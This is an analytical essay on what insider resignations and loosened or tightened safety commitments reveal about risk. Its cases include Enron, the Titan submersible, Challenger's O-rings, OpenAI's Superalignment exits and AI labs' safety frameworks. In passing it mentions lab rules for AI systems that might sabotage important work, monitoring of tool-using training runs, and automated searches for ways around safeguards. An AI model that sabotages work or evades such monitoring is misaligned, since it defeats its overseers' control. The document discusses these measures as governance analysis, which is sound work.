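A departure can also cause the trouble that follows it. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested this by studying 124 directors who died in office, because those departures weren't a response to expected trouble. They found no rise in bad events after the deaths, which suggests that the directors who chose to leave had seen trouble ahead, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Finance chiefs seem to be harder to replace. According to WashU Olin's *Research* (2025), the sudden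 death of one can double the likelihood of a restatement. A finance chief's exit may therefore create new problems as well as point to existing ones.

### Jeffrey Skilling leaves Enron

On August 14, 2001, Jeffrey Skilling resigned as chief executive of Enron, an American energy company, after six months in the post. He gave personal reasons. Enron went bankrupt that December, and a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2006.

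The exit deserved more suspicion than an average one. Few people spend years rising to the top of a large company and then leave within months without another job to go to, so *q* was small. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, saw the exit as a sign of trouble. The day after the announcement, she wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals." But she knew about the accounts, and her letter did not become public until January 2002.

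Outsiders could find a specific reason to doubt Enron's accounts before Skilling resigned. In September 2000 the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* questioned how energy traders, including Enron, calculated profits on contracts that would not pay out for years. Dyck and colleagues credit that edition with first exposing Enron, even though the press later called Watkins the whistleblower. For someone who had read the article, Skilling's resignation was a good prompt to look at the accounts again.

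### David Lochridge and the *Titan*

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built a submersible called *Titan* to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its hull was a cylinder of carbon fiber with a titanium dome at each end. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, repeated his safety concerns to Stockton Rush, the chief executive, and Rush asked him to inspect the vessel. The BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower* reports that Lochridge wanted to delay that year's dives, for which passengers had already paid deposits.

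Lochridge's report, OceanGate's *Cyclops 2 Quality Control Inspection Report* (2018), uses the vessel's earlier name and goes through the submersible part by part. He could see voids and delaminations (separated layers of carbon fiber) in pieces the manufacturer had cut from the ends of the hull, but he could not inspect the hull itself because engineers had already coated it. He wrote that the engineering director had refused to give him the pressure test records for the window. Before anyone dived in the vessel, he wanted a non-destructive inspection, which looks for flaws inside a material without damaging it, to establish whether the hull was intact.

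OceanGate fired Lochridge soon afterward. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. In OSHA's *OceanGate manned submersible Cyclops 2* (2018), an official called the matter "a new and fairly complex case". ABC13 reported that OceanGate then sued him for discussing confidential information with the agency. They settled in November 2018. The settlement required Lochridge to drop his countersuit and withdraw his complaint, according to GeekWire's *OceanGate whistleblower David Lochridge at Coast Guard hearing*.

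An outsider who came across the lawsuit in 2018 could not have learned much from the firing alone, since managers fire employees who are right as well as employees who are wrong and disruptive. Lochridge's request was more informative. He had asked for a test that could have proved him wrong, and a company confident in its hull would have had good reason to run it and show passengers the result. The company refused partly because a delay would have postponed the dives and cost it money, but that is not evidence that the untested hull was safe.

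*Titan* imploded on June 18, 2023, killing Rush and the four other people on board. The hull that failed was one OceanGate had built in 2020 to replace the one Lochridge had inspected, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). The NTSB found that the second hull had probably delaminated as *Titan* surfaced at the end of dive 80, counting dives made with the first hull. It failed on dive 88. The recovered pieces had wrinkles and voids. OceanGate had never tested the hull well enough to know how strong it was, and had misread sensor data that should have made it stop diving.

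Lochridge's photographs showed flaws in a hull that OceanGate later replaced, but his complaint about the company's methods remained correct. The replacement might have reassured someone who took his case as a warning about one batch of carbon fiber, but someone who took it as a warning that OceanGate didn't check its hulls would still have stayed away. His dismissal also didn't show that diving so deep was an unsolved problem, since the NTSB lists other crewed submersibles that can go below 4,000 meters.

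The US Coast Guard's final report on the Titan submersible, published in August 2025, called the deaths preventable. It singled out Rush as a major reason for the disaster (Deliso, 2025, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*). It also criticized OSHA for failing to follow up Lochridge's complaint (The Maritime Executive, 2025, *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan*). Lochridge had testified that the tragedy might not have happened if the agency had investigated (Sanchez and Hurley, CNN).

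### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. On May 14, 2024, both said they were leaving, and within days OpenAI had dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups.

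Leike gave his reasons on X on May 17. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and his team had struggled to get computing power. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. These complaints are about management, but he also wrote that the problems were "quite hard to get right", which is a claim about technical difficulty.

OpenAI had made that claim when it announced the team, saying it had no solution for steering or controlling a superintelligent AI. An outsider who had read the announcement already knew that Leike considered the problem hard and unsolved, so his resignation should not have changed their estimate of its difficulty. But it should have raised their estimate of the risk, because he was well placed to know whether the team was getting what it needed.

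Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. He also had an obvious personal reason to leave. In November 2023 he had voted with other board members to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Both men kept working on the same problem elsewhere, so they probably didn't think it was hopeless. Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar research, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

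### What OpenAI's exit agreements did to silence

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that same month that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

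Such an agreement makes silence almost useless as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of alarmed employees and 5 percent of others would criticize a company on leaving. A quiet exit would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.42, which would lower the estimated probability that the employee was alarmed from 20 percent to under 10. If an agreement silences nine in ten critics in both groups, the ratio becomes 0.94 and the estimate falls only to 19 percent. Criticism from the few who still speak is as strong as evidence as it was before. Outsiders who found quiet departures from OpenAI before May 2024 reassuring were mistaken, but they had no way to know it.

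Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had left in April 2024 without signing. He said the shares he expected to lose were worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He said he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AI that could match people at most work. Giving up that much money is strong evidence that he believed this. It can't show that he was right, and the belief was again about the company's conduct.

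In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. California's SB 53 has since given some protection to employees who assess catastrophic risks at the largest developers. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that similar protection in a 2002 law had led more employees to expose fraud, so legal protection alone may not make employees' silence much more informative.

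### Turnover, poaching and the departures of 2026

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 67 percent of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic. If people leave at a steady rate, that means about 18 percent of OpenAI's staff and 11 percent of Anthropic's leave each year. Rivals try hard to hire them away. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

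OpenAI lost far more safety staff in 2024 than ordinary turnover would explain. By Kokotajlo's count, the number of people there working on the safety of future, more capable AI fell from about 30 to 16. At 18 percent a year, a group of 30 would lose five or six. If each person decided independently, the chance of losing 14 would be about 3 in 10,000, so something must have affected many of them at once. Kokotajlo described people giving up one by one, without coordinating. The end of the team and Leike's complaints about priorities are enough to explain the departures, without any discovery that the technical problem was harder than people had thought.

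The departures that made headlines in early 2026 were more mixed. In February OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a group of six or seven people it had set up in 2024 to promote the company's mission among employees and the public. The members moved to other jobs in the company, and the team's head, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization. Whatever it meant for the company's priorities, closing a small team that mainly did communication is very weak evidence about whether advanced AI is hard to make safe.

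Mrinank Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic researching safeguards against misuse, resigned the same week. Many reports quoted the line in his public letter that "the world is in peril." He attributed this to a series of connected crises, including AI. Sharma also wrote that he had seen how hard it was for people, including himself and others at Anthropic, to let their values govern their actions. He mentioned no alarming test result and said he might study poetry. He was in a position to know about serious technical problems, but his letter mainly provides vague evidence of pressure inside the company.

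Others made more specific complaints, which had even less to do with technical difficulty. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that month over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. She objected that the company had not thought enough about surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human approval. An outsider who counted these exits with Leike's as a growing number of people fleeing dangerous AI would be combining four different complaints.

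Safety staff also move between AI companies. In early 2026 Anthropic recruited a safety research lead from OpenAI, and OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic. Such a move can show which employer a person prefers, but someone who thought nobody could build the technology safely would be unlikely to leave one AI company to join another one. Turnover is high even where safety is not the issue. By mid-February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left.

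### How departures change the people who stay

When worried people leave, the people who remain are on average less worried, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 engineers think its product is unsafe. In one year 15 of them leave, along with 5 of the other 70. Now 15 of the remaining 80 are worried, so the share has dropped from 30 percent to 19 percent. A staff survey would show growing confidence in the product, even though the product had not changed and the company had lost some of its most careful engineers. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that they would also have complained most effectively had they stayed.

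Fear can also silence people who are still worried. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate had used the firing of senior staff, and the threat of more firings, to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns (quoted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*). Lochridge testified that turnover was already very high when he worked there (Fortune, 2024). After he was dismissed, everyone at OceanGate knew that writing a critical inspection report could get them fired. An outsider who noticed fewer complaints from the company in later years should have considered fear at least as likely an explanation as a better submersible.

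A resignation can also inform colleagues who didn't know about the problem, and some may then resign too. If ten people leave because they trusted the first, an outsider still has only one opinion to weigh. The evidence would be much stronger if they had worked on different tests and left separately. Their own statements, with dates, are usually the best way to tell which of these happened.

Many people who disagree never leave, such as the engineers whom managers overruled before the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Outsiders usually hear about that kind of dissent only after an accident. They can estimate how likely they would have been to hear of it sooner by checking whether employees can object through a channel their managers don't control, and what happened to the last person who used it.

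## How to read safety commitments that are later loosened

Organizations loosen safety rules for several reasons, and only some of those reasons have anything to do with how hard the problem is. The designers of the space shuttle's boosters meant hot gas never to touch the rubber seals in the joints. It damaged the seals on flight after flight, and NASA gradually came to accept the damage in the years before *Challenger* launched over engineers' objections. After the accident, many people concluded that managers had known the danger and flown anyway. Critics of AI companies often reach a similar conclusion when a company weakens its safety framework, and sometimes they are right.

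### Why an organization loosens a rule

Some safety rules are stricter than the facts require. For decades American regulators kept most twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 they began to allow some of them to fly up to two hours away. Jet engines had turned out to be far more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for, and airlines had engine shutdown records to prove it. Airlines that wanted the longer limit had to meet extra requirements for maintenance and equipment. An outsider could see that new data came before the change and that other rules became stricter along with it. The change also saved airlines a lot of money, so a financial gain doesn't show that loosening a rule is unsafe.

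Other rules loosen because the problem proved harder than people hoped. In that case outsiders should see failed tests and missed dates, and the organization should still be spending money on the problem. The change will often come soon after a failed test, or when a product is close to a limit that the organization can't yet meet. The new rule may only require the organization to try for a result that the old rule required it to achieve. Other organizations should be struggling with the same requirement, since they face the same technical obstacles.

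Competition and deadlines can also force a company to loosen a rule. The change then tends to come just after a competitor's launch or just before the company's own deadline, with no new published data to support it, and it most helps the product that is running late. Unrelated rules may loosen too, because a hurried company has a reason to drop any slow procedure, even one that is easy to carry out.

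Technical difficulty and competition often work together to loosen a commitment. A hard requirement takes time to meet, and delay is more damaging when a rival is close. A company with no rivals might keep the same rule and take the extra years to meet it.

An example with invented numbers shows which clues matter. Suppose that 40 percent of loosened rules were too strict, 20 percent proved too hard to meet, and 40 percent got in the way of a schedule. A company loosens a rule shortly before releasing a product that would have broken it. The probability of this timing is 80 percent if the rule was too hard to meet or got in the way of a schedule. It is 30 percent if the rule was too strict, because people often reexamine a rule only when it is about to stop them. Outsiders then learn that the company had tried to meet the old rule and failed. The probability of that is 50 percent if the rule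 was too hard to meet, 10 percent if it got in the way of a schedule, and 5 percent if it was too strict.

| Explanation | At the start | After the timing | After the failed attempt as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule was too strict | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| The problem was harder than expected | 20% | 27% | 68% |
| Rivals or a schedule | 40% | 53% | 27% |

Commentators usually notice suspicious timing first. In this example, the timing halves the chance that the rule was too strict but barely raises the chance that the problem is hard, because a company in a hurry would have picked the same moment. The failed attempt is much more informative.

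### The O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters, made in Utah by Morton Thiokol, lifted the shuttle off the pad. Each was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings in each joint held back the burning gas, with the second ring behind the first as a backup.

Gas first eroded an O-ring in a booster joint on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. In December 1982 NASA concluded that the backup O-ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure, and reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup. NASA's rules did not normally allow such a part, so in March 1983 managers signed a formal waiver and the shuttle kept flying.

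In January 1985, during the coldest launch until then, hot gas blew soot past the first ring in two joints. In April it burned through the first ring in another joint and eroded the backup. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a constraint on further launches, then lifted it for each flight that followed. In July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order." Outsiders knew almost nothing of this until after the accident.

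On the evening of January 27, 1986, with temperatures forecast to fall well below freezing overnight, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch until the rings were at least 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. Mulloy objected that they were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. The next morning, gas burned through a joint in the right booster, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

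The most useful data for deciding whether to launch Challenger already existed, although Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* attributes the failure to persuade NASA to a lack of data. The discussion on the pre-launch call centered on flights with damaged O-rings, which had happened in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights with no damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Anyone with the full record had a stronger reason to wait than they could have inferred from any manager's behavior.

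### What the two loss estimates predicted

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

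The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011. If each flight carries the same independent risk *r*, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *r*)^135.

| | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 flights all safe | 79% | 99.98% |
| At least one loss in 135 flights | 74% | 0.13% |
| Exactly two losses in 135 flights | 24% | About 1 in 1.1 million |

NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th. That result is about 260,000 times more probable under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 than under management's 1 in 100,000. The actual rate, 1 in 68, doesn't prove that the engineers' estimate was exactly right. NASA redesigned the joint after 1986, and *Columbia* broke up for a different reason, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. But no plausible adjustment makes management's estimate credible.

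The first row of the table helps explain how managers could have kept believing their figure of 1 in 100,000. Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had returned safely 24 times. That record is only 1.27 times more probable if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000 than if it was 1 in 100, so it was very weak evidence for management's figure. People inside NASA gave it much more weight. Feynman found that the criteria for approving flights had developed a "gradually decreasing strictness," because a safe return counted as a reason to accept the same flaw again.

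Feynman gives the space shuttle's O-rings as an example. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of its radius deep. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But a safety factor is a margin beyond the load a part is expected to bear, and the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood the erosion well enough to rule out damage three times as deep on the next flight.

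### Why the waivers do not show that managers knew

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She told Times Higher Education, in an interview titled *Risk in the rules*, that she chose the case because she believed managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. She later realized that the actions she had thought were violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules."

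Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as saying that members of the commission mistook the formal waiver process for a reckless "waiving" of requirements. At NASA a waiver was a routine procedure with its own paperwork and reviews.

She calls this the normalization of deviance. Engineers saw a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring, and NASA formally acknowledged it. They studied the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and recorded that decision. The shuttle flew and came back. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original design, which allowed none. Each step was small and was supported by an engineering analysis. After several years, NASA was accepting damage that would have alarmed the same people at the start.

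If this account is right, the waivers are not evidence that managers knew the joint was unsafe. Managers who thought it safe would sign a waiver at least as readily as managers who thought it dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1. Even Feynman, who was much harsher on management, did not settle whether its figure of 1 in 100,000 was sincere. He thought managers might have been reassuring the government to keep their funding, or might have believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers.

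The waivers were still evidence of a problem with the joint for anyone who had not read the erosion reports, because a part that works as designed doesn't need a waiver. Each waiver also exposed another crew to the flaw, whatever managers believed.

Vaughan's account explains the managers' behavior better than Boisjoly's, since he was plainly alarmed six months before the Challenger launch. It also doesn't rule out schedule pressure, which can make a reassuring analysis easier to accept without anyone deciding to take a known risk. Outsiders may be unable to tell from the records whether people sincerely came to accept more risk over time or knowingly took a chance. It helps to compare the current rule with the first version, because the latest revision will nearly always look minor beside the one before it.

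### Broken promises and changed minds

When a company drops a safety rule, it will usually say that it has learned something, and its critics will say that it has broken a promise. One way to decide between them is to ask whether the company could have foreseen its reason for the change when it made the rule. Regulators let twin-engine planes fly up to two hours from an airport because of reliability records that did not exist when the limit was set at one hour. By contrast, every company knows that safety rules take time and that rivals may not follow them. A promise to wait is only useful if the company keeps it when waiting puts it at a disadvantage, so that disadvantage alone is a poor reason for abandoning it.

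The timing of the change also matters. A company that changes a rule openly, before any product reaches the limit, gives customers and staff a chance to object. If it waits until a product has crossed the limit, it avoids the rule in the situation it was written for.

Most AI companies reserve the right to amend their safety frameworks. That makes an amendment legitimate, but it also means outsiders should have trusted the original promise less. A company can break a promise over an easy problem or honestly change its mind over a hard one, so knowing which it did is less useful for estimating technical difficulty than for predicting whether it will keep its next promise.

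### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company had to have stronger safeguards in place before going further. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined. Anthropic keeps a public history of the revisions, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most of them. The table covers the main loosenings.

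| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It allowed six months between full rounds of tests, up from three | Frequent deadlines left teams less time for thorough tests |
| October 2024 | A set level of autonomy now led to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards | The abilities first chosen did not call for ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
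| May 2025 | It excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks at that level |
| February 2026 | It dropped its general promise to hold models back until safeguards were adequate | One company cannot keep risks low alone |
| July 2026 | It narrowed its definition of automated AI research | The threshold is for runaway self-improvement, which is hard to define |

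When Anthropic changed its policy in 2024, it made unusually specific admissions. It had finished one round of tests three days late, had left some basic techniques out of others, and in one area had not designed its tests to show the safety margin its policy required. That margin was meant to ensure that a model would stay below a dangerous threshold even if its effective computing power grew sixfold. Anthropic removed the requirement because its methods could not predict this with confidence. A company merely trying to save money would have had little reason to publish these admissions. The episode is fairly good evidence that measuring a model's dangerous abilities was harder than Anthropic expected in 2023, but weaker evidence about whether anyone can make such a model safe.

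The security change of May 2025 has the worst timing, because Anthropic made it on May 14 and released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 protections, on May 22. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published the same day as the model, treated the company's revisions as a retreat. Perhaps Anthropic could not secure its systems against its own most skilled staff in time, or did not want to delay a product. But outsiders can assess its stated reason. The standard was mainly about amateurs making weapons, and Anthropic argued that large numbers of them were more likely to get a model without safeguards by tricking the public version than by stealing a copy. That argument is reasonable for amateurs, but it would be a poor one for a model that could help a foreign government, because a government might well recruit an employee.

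The February 2026 rewrite, version 3, went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels." In version 3, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

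Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development of its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards. If a relevant competitor is close and lacks strong safeguards, neither condition holds. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appeared before such studies ended. Governments had acted slowly, and some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place. As an example, it cited a report in which the research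 organization RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and says that it would probably take help from the national security community.

Of the three explanations, excessive strictness fits worst, because Anthropic still recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry and so evidently doesn't think them unnecessary. Technical difficulty fits well. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Competition fits too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Most likely, Anthropic could not meet its own requirements while keeping pace with its rivals.

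The rewrite should still raise an outsider's estimate of the difficulty only a little. RAND's public judgment about security is more specific than anything the policy change could reveal. Anthropic's account of its ambiguous tests was more useful new information, because it is technical evidence that readers can weigh directly.

Many critics called the rewrite a broken promise. Some said Anthropic employees had assured them that the earlier policy bound the company to stop, even if it had to stop alone. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, and says it recognized at the start that the later safeguards might be impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would step in by then. A failed forecast about governments is a reason to change one's mind. Competition is a weaker reason, because Anthropic had foreseen it. In a footnote to version 2.0, in October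 2024, the company wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The rewrite went further than this exception by removing the general rule. Anthropic deserves some credit for making the change openly and before it reached the higher levels, but people who had relied on the old wording lost a real assurance.

Other rules became stricter at the same time. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months and, in some cases, submit it to outside reviewers. It also sets nonbinding public safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of them, building an automated system to find ways around its own safeguards, nearly three months early. The research organization GovAI values the added transparency but points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it still depends largely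 on the company's own reporting. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse.

The current definition of automated AI research is worth comparing with its first version, the kind of comparison NASA failed to make. In March 2025, extra requirements applied once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. By July 2026, the threshold was a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that was plausibly due to AI. The July revision also clarified that the second condition does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic's reasons for each step are sensible, and a separate rule, which can apply earlier, now covers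 AI systems that might sabotage important work. Even so, the threshold rose while models were approaching it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) at least lists the threshold changes near the front.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks great to people who consider the problems difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim to those who think the problems are much harder than that. This is a fair description of the disagreement. But if a reader's opinion of Anthropic's conduct depends on how hard they already think the problem is, they can't use that opinion as new evidence of its difficulty.

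### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic made allowances for rivals' behavior in a footnote in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI made similar allowances in 2025. In a February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company uses them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This argument is sound for protecting a model against theft, since a thief can target whichever company is easiest to rob, but it is less convincing for a danger that a company's own model creates by itself.

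Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition and said that democracies should lead in AI. Human rights groups condemned the change. The change is not evidence that a technical problem is hard, because a company can decline a weapons contract without solving any research problem.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its 2023 Preparedness Framework that allows the company to change its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, any adjustment must not increase the overall level of risk. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, was among the clause's critics.

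OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. The company promised new reports on its safeguards.

In the clause on rivals, OpenAI admits that competition might lead it to lower its requirements, so outsiders don't need to infer that from the timing. The Decoder also notes that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The clause is almost no evidence of how hard the technical problem is, because a company could want the same freedom whether its safeguards were hard to build or merely slow.

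Dropping the disinformation tests is more ambiguous. OpenAI may have judged the rule too strict, and Fortune notes that persuasive ability is not necessarily dangerous. But Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September, so a rival looking at much the same technology reached the opposite conclusion. OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026, in its framework for complying with California's law, so the tests were evidently possible to run.

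By April 2025 all three companies had made some of their commitments depend on what others did. As with missing safety reports, a clause that every company shares is weak evidence against any one of them. Such clauses also mean that when one company loosens its rules, it can give the others grounds to follow.

### When companies tighten their rules

Competition pushes companies to loosen their rules, so a company that tightens them to its own disadvantage gives outsiders better evidence that something is wrong. OpenAI did this in August 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had also seen early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold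 on the largest planned run of that kind. New monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models could use tools.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company would also revise its framework. The other clues are consistent with the stated reason, since there was new data, a model was near a limit, and the company lost time and money. OpenAI was also responding to an embarrassing incident, which would have prompted some visible action whatever its engineers thought. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, making it the first the company had rated that highly, and said that it needed stronger safeguards. The revised framework could still loosen some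 rules while tightening others, so outsiders will have to compare the two texts line by line.

Anthropic tightened its practice without first restoring its old promise. In November 2026, it activated part of its policy shortly before its planned stock market listing (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Holding back products is expensive for a company about to sell shares, though it may reassure regulators and cautious investors.

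Anyone who read the February rewrite as proof that Anthropic would never hold back a model was proved wrong within a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down. He describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time. Two days after the pause, Anthropic still listed the July text as the current version of its policy.

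## How to read a race, and how to read who drops out

People who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous often point to the companies building it. They argue that executives there see evidence nobody else sees and would stop if they believed their own warnings. Since the companies have mostly sped up, the doubters conclude that the technology must be fairly safe and the warnings must be marketing. Other people conclude from the same race that the technology is dangerous, because anyone who warns of a catastrophe and hurries toward it must be too reckless to be trusted with it.

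### Two conclusions from one race

The argument that insiders would stop is strongest where they would share the harm. A tobacco executive can sell cigarettes without smoking, but an AI executive could not escape a disaster that killed everyone. Many AI executives are already rich, so more money would be a poor reason to accept a serious risk of death. A company might also warn that its product may soon be too powerful without believing it, because the warning makes the product sound impressive.

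But the argument assumes that stopping would remove the danger. In a 2023 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), OpenAI said it was building the technology despite the risks because it expected a much better world as a result and thought stopping everyone from building it would be very hard. Suppose an executive puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent if her own company wins the race and 25 percent if a rival does (invented figures). Her reasoning may be self-serving, but it will keep her in the race even though she thinks the technology is terribly dangerous.

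The charge of recklessness is strongest as a claim about the effects of haste. A company that cuts its testing short to beat a rival will miss faults, whatever its executives believe. Haste is much weaker evidence that the problem is hard, because companies also race to release simple products, as toy companies do before Christmas.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up when competing to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams,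 so when *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

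*s* = µ / (*en*)

or at full precautions if that figure is more than 1. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, and therefore less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is, so a close race is the most dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ set to 2.

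| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
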